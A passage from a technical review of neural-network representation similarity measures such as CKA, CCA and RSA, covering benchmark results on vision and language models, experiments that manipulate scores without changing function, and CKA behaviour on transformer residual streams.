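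Each sublayer normalises the incoming vector, multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, applies attention or the feed-forward step, and adds the result to the residual stream. The researchers recorded activations after each of these four operations. The table gives the percentage of correct matches; guessing would be right about 8 per cent of the time.

| Measure | After normalising | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward | Residual stream |
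|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| CCA, mean squared | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |

Mean squared CCA scores higher than linear CKA at three of the four points, and by more than 20 percentage points on the residual stream. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that every measure passes, and that RBF CKA and mean squared CCA do slightly better than the others.

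The claim that CKA works and CCA fails therefore holds for convolutional networks whose layers differ greatly in width, but not in general. The transformer layers all have the same width, so width could not bias CCA towards particular layers, and there were far more tokens than units, which limited accidental correlations.

CKA still has one advantage over CCA here. CCA gives the same scores before and after the scaling step because it ignores any stretching of individual units. Linear CKA improves from 78.6 to 95.6 per cent at that step, and its similarity map shows a checkerboard in which attention sublayers resemble each other and feed-forward sublayers resemble each other. The pattern is consistent across the ten networks, so the learned scales contain real information that CCA discards.

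The choice of kernel also matters more than it did for the image networks. On the residual stream, RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4 is right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for linear CKA, so the claim that the two versions "usually agree" is not a good reason to use linear CKA here. However, a user could not have known from the data beforehand to choose a bandwidth of 0.4.

The assumed right answer is again the sublayer in the same position, which is a stricter criterion for the residual stream because neighbouring states differ by a single update and may be nearly the same. A match that is off by one sublayer still counts as a complete failure, so some of linear CKA's errors on the residual stream may be near misses.

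### Do scores follow changes in function?

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) wanted a measure to respond to changes that affect what a network can do and to ignore other changes. They compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance and three forms of CCA, mostly on BERT, an early transformer language model. Projection-weighted CCA did best of the three CCA variants, so they concentrated on that one.

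The first of two initial, informal checks used five pairs of BERT models pretrained from different random seeds. According to projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. According to CKA, layer 7 of the other model was closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance fell between the two, distinguishing layers four or five apart.

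This is consistent with CCA's good results on the translation encoders. All the candidate layers in that test belonged to the other network, so anything that makes two networks look different in general affected every candidate. Ding and colleagues compared distances between networks with distances within one, where such an effect matters.

In the second check, they deleted the principal directions of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and compared the remaining activations with the originals. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the score more than changing the random seed did. To see how much the deletions mattered, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative sentences using the remaining activations.

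| Measure | Share of directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy was 80 per cent before any deletion, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By the time linear CKA detected the damage, the probe had lost more than half of this 30-point advantage.

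The formula for linear CKA explains why. If one keeps only the k largest directions of a representation, its score against the original is

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{linear}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

The Procrustes score uses the same expression but without squaring the eigenvalues. BERT's last layer has 768 units, so deleting 97 per cent of the directions leaves about 23. If the variances fall off as in the earlier example (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on), the 23 largest directions contain 52 per cent of the variance. The Procrustes score is then 0.72 and linear CKA is 0.99.

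Ding and colleagues then replaced these checks with a general procedure:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as random seed or layer.
2. Pick a measure of function, such as the accuracy of a probe, and take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference.
3. For every other representation, record its dissimilarity to the reference and the difference in accuracy.
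4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists.

The table gives the Spearman correlations for the language models. A high value means that representations further from the reference also differ more from it in accuracy.

| What varies | Measure of function | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
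| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted directions | Probe, sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Both seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Both seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Linear CKA does slightly better than Procrustes distance when the layer varies, but clearly worse on deleted directions and on HANS. The deletion result partly reflects the test's design, because the test removes the lowest-variance directions first and linear CKA gives those the least weight.

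The HANS result is harder to dismiss. It comes from 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on HANS, a collection of pairs meant to catch models that rely on shared words. Ding and colleagues computed the similarity scores only on ordinary pairs, yet the scores partly predicted which copies would differ on HANS. CKA's deficit was statistically significant at most layers. The result also changes how to read the first check, because some differences between seeds affect behaviour even though CKA gives them little weight.

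All three measures do poorly in the last two rows. The 100 smaller BERT models in those rows differed in both their pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, and Ding and colleagues offered them as a challenge for future measures. Averaged over all the language tests, Procrustes distance scores 0.580 and linear CKA 0.557. On image networks, Procrustes distance averages 0.303 and linear CKA 0.307. The evidence against CKA is thus specific to small directions and to behaviour on unusual inputs.

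In this test, the larger the difference in accuracy between a representation and the best one, the further apart a measure should place them. But two networks can be equally accurate and make different mistakes, and a measure that detects this scores lower. Ding and colleagues chose the best network as the reference partly to limit this problem, since two poor networks may differ from each other even more than from a good one. They also expected correlations well below 1, because accuracy on one task reflects only one of the ways in which representations can differ.

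### ReSi: six tests and 24 measures

*ReSi* extended this approach in 2024 to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). It included RSA, which Ding and colleagues had left out. Each of its six tests makes its own assumption about the right answer.

| Test | What the test compares | Assumed right answer |
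|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ten networks that differ only in random seed | The more similar two networks are, the closer their accuracies |
| Outputs | The same networks | The more similar two networks are, the closer their individual predictions |
| Random labels | Groups trained with different shares of random labels | Networks are more similar within a group than between groups |
| Shortcuts | Groups whose training data contained an artificial clue to the label, with varying reliability | As above |
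| Augmentation | Groups trained on data altered to different degrees | As above |
| Layer order | Layers of one network | The nearer two layers are, the more similar |

The language models were BERT, its variant ALBERT, and SmolLM2, a newer model with 1.7 billion parameters. The activations came from the last hidden layer in all tests except the layer-order test. CKA was linear, and RSA used correlation distance with a Spearman comparator.

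Across all tests, linear CKA ranked first on language models, eighth on image models and eleventh on graph models. RSA did not stand out overall. For language models, *ReSi* recommends CKA or distance correlation, which is a centred form of RSA. The gap between CKA and RSA in this benchmark is therefore at least partly due to differences in how distances are processed.

The overall ranks do not show how modest the results are. The scores below are for BERT on a dataset of film-review sentences. In the accuracy, output and layer-order tests, they are Spearman correlations. In the three tests with groups, they are areas under a precision–recall curve, where a measure that separates the groups perfectly scores 1 and a random measure scores roughly the share of pairs that belong to the same group.

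| Test | Linear CKA | RSA | Best of the 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.06 | −0.23 | 0.35 |
| Outputs | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Layer order | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

In this example linear CKA does not come first on any test, and it ties with RSA on two and does worse on one. It probably ranks first on language models because it seldom does badly rather than because it does especially well. A researcher with a particular question would do better to look at the test closest to that question. For instance, the measures that compare nearest neighbours were best at detecting reliance on shortcuts in BERT.

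*ReSi* includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the representations are first scaled to the same overall size. In the test with random labels, the scaled version scores 0.49 and the unscaled one 0.86. The overall size of the activations, which CKA ignores by construction, apparently helps to distinguish a BERT model that has learned the task from one that has memorised random labels.

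The results differ again for image models. For one ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, linear CKA separated the random-label groups perfectly, while RSA scored 0.75. RSA scored higher than linear CKA on augmentation (0.98 versus 0.90) and layer order (0.97 versus 0.87).

In the tests with groups, the researchers assume that different training produced different representations. They checked that the networks behaved as intended, but they acknowledge that two networks with identical behaviour can work differently inside. If that happens within a group, a measure that correctly detects the difference gets a lower score.

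### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) reports *ReSi*'s accuracy and output tests for BERT and SmolLM2 side by side, on the same film-review sentences.

| Measure | Accuracy, BERT | Accuracy, SmolLM2 | Outputs, BERT | Outputs, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Distance correlation | −0.10 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
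| AD-CKA (several layers) | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

Neither CKA nor RSA tracks differences in accuracy on BERT, but both do to some extent on SmolLM2. Each correlation is computed from 45 pairs of only ten networks, so the pairs are not independent. Even if they were, correlations of up to about 0.3 in either direction would often occur by chance, so small differences between measures in this table mean little. The results also differ more between the two models than between most of the measures, so any ranking based on a single model calls for caution.

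The last row is a new measure that combines several layers of each network. Khandait and Gerken start from the centred Gram matrix of a layer, multiply it by a small constant α and add 1/n to every entry:

$$P=\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}+\alpha\,HKH$$

If α is small enough, P has no negative entries, and each row sums to 1. P can then serve as a table of probabilities for a random walk between inputs. AD-CKA (AD stands for alternating diffusion) multiplies the P matrices of several layers together in each network, then compares the two networks' products the way CKA compares Gram matrices.

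After centring, the random walk reduces to the product of the layers' centred Gram matrices, up to a constant. This is because the rows and columns of HKH sum to zero, so the constant and centred parts do not mix when the matrices are multiplied. A pattern among the inputs stays strong in this product only if it is strong in every layer included.

The same algebra applies to multi-scale CKA, a simpler variant that raises the P matrix of a single layer to a power t. Centring leaves (HKH)ᵗ, so multi-scale CKA is ordinary CKA with every eigenvalue of HKH raised to the power t. This gives even more weight to the directions with the largest eigenvalues. On the two language models, its scores are close to those of ordinary CKA or somewhat lower.

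AD-CKA also does better than ordinary CKA on Ding and colleagues' challenge, raising the rank correlation from 0.23 to 0.41 on antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 on numbers. These gains are encouraging, but the comparison on *ReSi* gave AD-CKA an advantage. The older measures used one layer, while Khandait and Gerken applied AD-CKA to layers spread through the network for the accuracy test and to the deepest layers for the output test, because they had found that those choices worked best. Someone who did not already know the right answer would not know which layers to pick.

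The assumptions are the same as in the original benchmarks, but they suit comparisons of whole networks better, because accuracy and outputs are properties of a network rather than of a single layer.

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether a measure can tell families of networks apart. They compared 35 image models from six families, which differed in architecture (convolutional networks, transformers and two hybrids) and in whether training used labels. For each measure they computed d′, which is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

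| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA, Spearman comparator | 3.95 |
| Soft matching of individual units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes alignment | 3.03 |
| Linear regression | 2.02 |

RSA separated the families best in Wu and colleagues' test, although its result on *ReSi* was unremarkable. Among the other three measures, those that allow less freedom in fitting one representation to another separated the families better. Linear regression allows the most freedom. Soft matching allows the least because it only pairs units, though it may split one unit among several. Wu and colleagues did not test CKA, so their ranking is not evidence that RSA is better than CKA at this task.

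Some of the separation may also come from how the activations were recorded. The activations for convolutional networks were the network's own pooled features, while those for transformers were averages of the image patch vectors.

Wu and colleagues take the right answer to be that models of the same family are more alike than models of different families. They acknowledge that this is a human intuition and that models from different families may converge on similar representations. If the models do converge, a measure that correctly gives them a high similarity gets a lower d′. A high d′ is therefore useful for choosing a measure to sort models by type, but it is a poor reason to trust that measure to show whether different types of model have become alike.

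## Changing the score without changing the network, and the reverse

In the benchmarks, researchers had to assume how similar the networks really were. A manipulation experiment partly avoids this problem, because the researcher makes a known change and observes the score. With both CKA and RSA, it is possible to change the activations while keeping the network's behaviour the same, or to change the behaviour while keeping the score the same.

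### One distant input

In the earlier four-input example, a single distant input decided the CKA ranking. The same can happen with a thousand inputs. Suppose that in both networks n − 1 inputs lie around a centre, at a mean squared distance of 1 from it, and the last input lies at distance a from the centre, in a direction in which the others do not vary. Let c be the linear CKA of the other inputs alone, and let S be the sum of their squared eigenvalues, assumed to be the same in both networks.

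1. The distant input adds one principal direction to each network, with eigenvalue A = a²(n−1)/n.
2. Both new directions arrange the inputs identically, with one input on one side and all the rest together on the other. This adds A² to the numerator of CKA, which was cS.
3. Each network's sum of squared eigenvalues rises from S to S + A².

The score is therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{linear}}=\frac{cS+A^2}{S+A^2}=c+(1-c)\,w,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+n^2/(\gamma a^4)}$$

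where γ is the effective dimension of the other inputs. As a grows, w tends to 1, and so does CKA, whatever the value of c.

The distant input belongs to n − 1 of the n(n−1)/2 pairs that RSA compares, a share of 2/n. In Spearman RSA, these pairs have the highest ranks in both networks, however far away the input is. If the distances are otherwise unrelated between the two networks, this raises the score from 0 to only about 6/n.

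The table gives the scores for 1,000 inputs, 999 of which are unrelated normal noise with an effective dimension of 50. The scores don't account for accidental correlations among the noise inputs.

| Distance a | Linear CKA | RSA, Euclidean distances, Pearson | RSA, Euclidean distances, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.006 |
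| 30 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.006 |

Pearson RSA is even more sensitive than CKA here. In 50 dimensions the distances among the ordinary inputs are all close to 1.4, so the few large distances account for most of the variance. Spearman RSA is protected because it compares only ranks, but RSA with another comparator may not be protected at all.

If the input is distant in only one network, the score falls instead. For two networks that are otherwise identical, linear CKA is √(1−w), which is 0.82 at distance 10, 0.33 at distance 20 and 0.16 at distance 30. Adding inputs reduces this effect only slowly. With 1,000 inputs, w reaches one half at a distance of about 12, and with 10,000 it does so at about 38.

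Debiased CKA is unaffected by a single distant input of this kind. If the origin is at the centre of the other inputs, the distant input's dot product with each of them is zero, and debiasing removes its dot product with itself. But two distant inputs in the same place have a large dot product with each other, which debiasing keeps, so the score again tends to 1. Debiasing therefore does not protect against a small group of unusual inputs, such as earlier work found in very wide and very deep image networks.

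### Moving a group of inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied the case in which the two representations start out identical. They copy a representation X, leave a share ρ of the inputs where they are, and move all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy tends to

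$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where m is the mean activation of the inputs that stayed, measured from the overall mean, and γ is the effective dimension of X. The reason is that a large move leaves the copy with essentially one direction, which separates the inputs that moved from those that did not. The score then measures how much of X's own variation follows the same split. The direction of the move does not matter.

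The move has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the move. CKA can then fall close to zero while the network computes exactly what it did before.

Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data consisting of two 1,000-dimensional cubes of 10,000 points each. The cubes lay side by side without overlapping, and the researchers moved one away in a random direction. Each cube kept its internal arrangement and the two stayed separate, yet linear CKA soon fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11. RBF CKA fell in much the same way when the bandwidth was half the median distance or equal to it.

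RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median did not change, but this does not make it robust, because in 1,000 dimensions a kernel this narrow gives almost any pair of representations a high score.

They then took the activations of 10,000 training images from the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They found boundaries that separate the classes with about 91 per cent accuracy and moved the activations of one class in a direction that did not cross them. Linear CKA between the original and altered activations dropped almost to zero, although the same linear classifier could still sort both with over 90 per cent accuracy. Moving the activations of a single image also lowered the score greatly, but they had to be moved much further.

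Moving a large group of inputs can also lower Spearman RSA. Suppose two equal-sized groups of inputs overlap completely, and one of them moves far away at right angles to all the existing variation. Every squared distance between the groups grows by the same amount, so these distances keep their order but all become larger than the distances within the groups. Spearman RSA between the old and new activations falls from 1 to about 0.5 and stays there however far the group moves, while linear CKA approaches 0 as the distance grows.

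The scores are arguably correct, because a class that moves far from the others has changed the geometry. But they are a problem for anyone who reads a low score as evidence that two networks work differently.

### Rewriting a CKA map

Researchers often draw a CKA map, a table of the scores between every pair of layers in a network, and interpret its patterns. Davari and colleagues tested whether they could produce a pattern of their choice. They retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier to reproduce both its original outputs and a target map. Whenever accuracy on held-out images fell by more than a set tolerance, the procedure gave the target map less weight.

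| Target for the map | Accuracy (%), linear CKA | Accuracy (%), RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, no target | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| High score between first and last layer | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| High scores between all layers | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Low scores between all layers | 85.4 | 84.3 |

The RBF version used a bandwidth of 0.8 times the median, one of the settings that matched layers almost perfectly in Kornblith and colleagues' tests. The method could also produce maps that looked roughly like a Christmas tree or a sword, with accuracies between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent.

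Wide networks often have a large block of layers with very similar representations, and researchers had drawn conclusions from this block. Davari and colleagues took ResNet-34 networks two, four and five times the normal width and trained them to match the CKA map of the normal-width network. The blocks disappeared, and accuracy changed from 93.9 to 93.3 per cent at twice the normal width, from 93.7 to 94.1 per cent at four times, and from 93.7 to 93.2 per cent at five times. A wide network can therefore perform well without the block.

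In the small classifier with high scores between all layers, training alone had produced the kind of displacement used in the theorem. A plot of the last hidden layer showed part of one class far from everything else.

These results show what is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, and that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications. They urge the most caution when nobody controls or knows how a model was trained, as with many downloadable models. The evidence on function is also limited to accuracy on ordinary test images, and the retrained classifiers may differ on unusual inputs, as the BERT copies did on HANS.

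### Similarity that comes from the inputs

A score can also be high because of the stimuli. Suppose one network responds only to shape and another only to colour, and a researcher shows them red circles and blue squares. Both networks group the circles together and the squares together, so their RDMs are proportional and RSA is 1 with any comparator. Linear CKA is also 1. With many stimuli that combine the shapes and colours equally often, both scores fall to about 0. Dujmović and colleagues have raised this confounding as an objection to RSA. The similarity is real for the confounded stimuli, so using ranks or adding more stimuli of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, but choosing stimuli that separate the features does.

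*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, by Cui, Kumar and colleagues, examines a more general version of the problem. Photographs with similar pixels tend to get similar activations in the first layers of almost any network, so two networks can have a high CKA because both preserve some of the similarities between the raw images. Cui, Kumar and colleagues made two nearly random networks by adding strong, independent noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. On 20 images, the CKA between the first layers of these networks was 0.99. A trained ResNet-18 and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10 scored lower, at 0.95.

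A sample of twenty images is also small enough to inflate the scores. But Davari and colleagues also found high CKA between the early layers of a normally trained network, an untrained one and one that had memorised random labels, even though the networks' filters looked completely different.

Cui and colleagues correct the scores by regression:

1. Compute the Gram matrix K₀ of the raw inputs, using the same kernel as for the activations.
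2. For each network, find the multiple of K₀ that comes closest to its Gram matrix K, and subtract it. The multiplier is α = ⟨K₀, K⟩/⟨K₀, K₀⟩, where ⟨·,·⟩ is the sum of the entrywise products.
3. The remainder may have negative eigenvalues, which no Gram matrix can have. Set these to zero and rescale the result.
4. Compute CKA from the two corrected matrices.

For RSA, the correction subtracts a multiple of the input distances from each RDM and takes the Spearman correlation of what is left, so step 3 is unnecessary. In the illustration, it lowers the random pair's score to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, so the trained pair now scores higher, as expected.

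A larger test used 50 pairs of random ResNets and 50 pairs in which one network was trained on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-10. Cui and colleagues expected the trained pairs to share simple visual features in early layers. They measured the share of trained pairs that scored clearly above the random pairs, averaged over eight blocks of layers. The correction raised this share from 24 to 50 per cent for CKA and from 2 to 25 per cent for Spearman RSA. Without the correction, RSA was therefore almost useless for this purpose, even though it is resistant to distant inputs. In the last four blocks, no measure detected any of the trained pairs.

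The correction matters most when the scores come from different datasets. Cui and colleagues further trained copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences. They expected a copy to stay closer to the original model if its language was closer to English, the model's largest source of training text. Across the languages, the rank correlation between this expectation and CKA was −0.23 without the correction and 0.72 with it. In another test, all the scores came from CIFAR-10 images and were used to predict which networks would have similar accuracy on distorted images. There, the correction raised the average correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

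Cui and colleagues say that ordinary CKA is adequate for comparing networks on a single dataset, and that the input structure can be of interest in neuroscience. The correction also assumes that this structure is simply added to the Gram matrix, which is less plausible in deep layers. If two networks have learned to preserve the same property of the images, subtracting it removes a real similarity. It seems best to report the corrected score next to the ordinary one and to include untrained networks as a further comparison.

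### Joining one network to another

A more direct test of function is whether one network can use another's activations. Csiszárik and colleagues tracked CKA while training the linear layer that connects the two halves of the joined networks described earlier. They first fitted the layer to the second network's activations by least squares, then trained it to reproduce that network's outputs. The joined network improved during training, but CKA between the converted activations and the second network's own activations fell. The share of variance explained by regression had to fall too, because training started from its maximum.

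In another experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues joined a ResNet to itself through a layer that at first changed nothing. They then trained this layer to lower the CKA between the altered and original activations while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy stayed essentially the same. The converted activations of one ResNet and the activations of another had an average CKA of 0.92. Activations that work equally well in the same network can therefore have a lower CKA than activations from two different networks.

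It is even easier to change the network's output without changing the score. If a layer's activations are randomly rotated and passed to the unchanged next layer, their CKA with the original activations is exactly 1, but the network will usually fail because its later weights were trained on the original directions. Csiszárik and colleagues therefore point out that CKA alone cannot be used to find a good connecting layer, since a high score does not show whether the activations have the rotation the network needs.

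### Different units, same geometry

A rotation can also change which features each unit represents without changing the score. Suppose one network has a unit for feature f₁ and another for f₂, while a second network has the mixed units (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2. Their Gram matrices are identical, so CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances both equal 1.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, produced such a difference in small convolutional networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They gave half of the networks an extra training objective that pushed units with the same preferred digit towards the same pattern of responses. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent. To compare how the units were organised, they treated each unit as a point whose position depends on its responses to all the stimuli. They then used a score based on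 the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to measure how well the distances among one network's units matched those among another's.

| Measure | Two ordinary networks | Ordinary and specialised network |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of unit organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |

These are averages over 20 random seeds. The specialised networks also relied on more separate sets of units for different digits. Their accuracy on strongly blurred images was 28.2 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference.

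Bertram and colleagues found a related effect when they selected units from recordings of the mouse retina and visual cortex. RSA and CKA scores between a subset and the whole population were near their maximum when the subset contained about 5 per cent of the units, even if those units were chosen at random. A subset spread over all types of unit scored nearly the same as one concentrated in a few types. They found the same result with a vision transformer.

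They conclude that such findings limit the conclusions RSA and CKA can support but don't invalidate either measure. This seems right. CKA is invariant to rotations by design, so no correction to it will show whether two networks use the same circuits. That requires a measure that compares individual units.

### What CKA implies about linear decoding

CKA is still connected with function. In 2024 Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams showed a link between similarity measures of this kind and linear decoding, the prediction of a quantity from a weighted sum of a layer's units. A short calculation shows this link for linear CKA. Let K and L be the centred Gram matrices of X and Y, and let z be a list of n target values, one for each input.

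1. A simple decoder weights each unit by its dot product with the target. Its weights are Xᵀz, and its predictions are XXᵀz = Kz. Apart from a constant, linear regression with a very large penalty on the weights gives the same predictions.
2. The same decoder on the other network predicts Lz. The agreement between the two sets of predictions is their dot product, zᵀKLz.
3. Now draw the target values at random, independently, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average agreement is tr(KL), the numerator of CKA.
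4. The average squared lengths of the predictions are tr(K²) and tr(L²). Dividing by the square root of their product gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{linear}}=\frac{\mathbb E\,[(Kz)\cdot(Lz)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\lVert Kz\rVert^2\;\mathbb E\,\lVert Lz\rVert^2}}$$

Linear CKA is therefore the average agreement between two heavily penalised linear decoders over all possible targets. This gives the score a functional meaning, but it can be high even when decoding from one representation fails completely on the target of interest. In the earlier example with a CKA of 0.995, a label that varies only along one of X's fifty small directions can be decoded perfectly from X but is uncorrelated with everything in Y.

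The earlier formula for deleting the smallest directions also gives the highest linear CKA that a representation can have with a target if it contains none of the target's principal directions except the k largest. If the target's variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the limit is 0.78 with one direction and 0.97 with nine. An optimiser could therefore reach 0.97 without any of the information needed for a task if that information lies in the tenth direction. The limit depends on the variances, so no single threshold guarantees that the information is present.

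### CKA as a training target

Training a network to raise its CKA with another network should help only if CKA captures something useful. In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) tried this with networks that normally learn a task badly. They paired each with a guide network of a type better suited to the task, whose weights stayed fixed, and added 1 − CKA to the training loss for each pair of corresponding layers. The guide was either fully trained or had random weights.

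| Network and task | No guide | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide fully connected, ImageNet (%) | 34.1 | 43.0 | 39.5 |
| Deep fully connected, ImageNet (%) | 1.7 | 7.5 | 13.1 |
| Deep convolutional, ImageNet (%) | 70.0 | 78.9 | 68.2 |
| Recurrent, copying a sequence (%) | 14.4 | 23.3 | 42.6 |
| Transformer, parity of a bit string (%) | 72.0 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Recurrent, language modelling (perplexity) | 69.2 | 40.0 | 59.6 |

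In the ImageNet figures, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five guesses. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. A trained guide helped in all six cases. An untrained guide helped in four, and in two of these it helped more than the trained one.

The gains show that the arrangement of the inputs in a suitable network contains something another network can use. The gains from untrained guides are harder to interpret, because those guides have learned nothing about the task. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest that these guides pass on a bias built into their architecture. The deep fully connected network also kept the benefit when the researchers removed its guide after 150 training steps, so that guide may mostly have provided a better starting point. The scores came from batches of 256 inputs without a correction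 for sample size, and a network could have raised them slightly just by spacing its inputs more evenly.

Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025), in *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, replaced a network's layers one at a time with layers of a different type. They trained the new layers to match the old ones under CKA, then trained the finished network on the task. Converting a ResNet-18 to a fully connected network this way lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69.7 to 62.1 per cent. Accuracy was 40.0 per cent when they replaced all the layers at once and trained with the same amount of computation. Replacing the attention layers of GPT-2, an early language model, with recurrent ones raised its perplexity from 37.5 to 50.6, instead of to 119.4.

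In the image experiment, a higher final CKA went with higher accuracy. But untrained starting networks did nearly as well, with 60.9 per cent accuracy and a perplexity of 58.3. A measure based on nearest neighbours also gave similar gains (60.3 per cent accuracy and a perplexity of 47.4), so the benefit is not specific to CKA.

These gains are compatible with Davari and colleagues' manipulations. Training a network on a task while also raising CKA at many layers can lead it to a useful solution, even though an optimiser can give the same network almost any CKA map if it only has to preserve the existing outputs.

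## CKA on transformer activations

Davari and colleagues showed how much a few inputs with activations far from the rest can change a CKA score by placing those inputs by hand. In transformers, ordinary training produces such inputs, along with a few units of extreme variance. Transformers also carry most of each layer's input forward unchanged. These properties affect both CKA and RSA scores, as do the researcher's choices of layer output, token and text.

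### The residual stream

Layer ℓ adds an update f_ℓ to the residual stream, so the stream after that layer is h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + f_ℓ. Neighbouring layers therefore have high CKA even if their updates have nothing in common. Suppose the stream starts from zero, the updates of different layers are uncorrelated, and every update has the same covariance matrix Σ.

1. The stream after layer ℓ is the sum of ℓ updates, so its covariance matrix is ℓΣ. After a later layer m it is mΣ.
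2. Both sums contain the first ℓ updates, so the covariance between the two layers is ℓΣ.
3. Putting these covariances into the formula for linear CKA gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}(h_\ell,h_m)=\frac{\ell^2\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F^2}{\ell\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F\cdot m\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F}=\frac{\ell}{m}$$

Linear CKA is 0.95 between layers 20 and 21, and 0.05 between layers 1 and 21. Its average over all pairs of layers is exactly 0.5, however many layers there are. If the updates to the residual stream are normally distributed, Pearson RSA on squared distances and RBF CKA with a wide bandwidth give about the same values. The residual stream therefore raises all three scores for neighbouring layers.

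In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein use this case as a reference for sixteen open-weight language models. They averaged the token vectors within each of 10,000 web passages and computed linear CKA between all pairs of layers. Their summary measure, effective depth, simplifies to L/(1 + (L−1)c̄), where L is the number of layers and c̄ is the average CKA over all pairs, so we can convert their results back to average CKA to within about 0.02.

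| Model | Layers | Average CKA, trained | Average CKA, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Fifteen of the sixteen trained models have an average CKA above 0.5, but so do the untrained networks in the table, so a high average is not evidence of learning. Training raised the average in the Qwen models and lowered it in Llama. Gahtan and colleagues call the effect of training modest because effective depth divided by the number of layers changes by at most 0.018. However, average CKA changes by 0.27 for Qwen3.5-2B.

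The conversion also shows that a lower effective depth per layer need not mean more similar layers. Among five Qwen3.5 models, those with a lower ratio did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation −0.90). But the larger models have more layers, which lowers the ratio by itself, and their average CKA falls from 0.92 in the smallest model to 0.74 in the largest.

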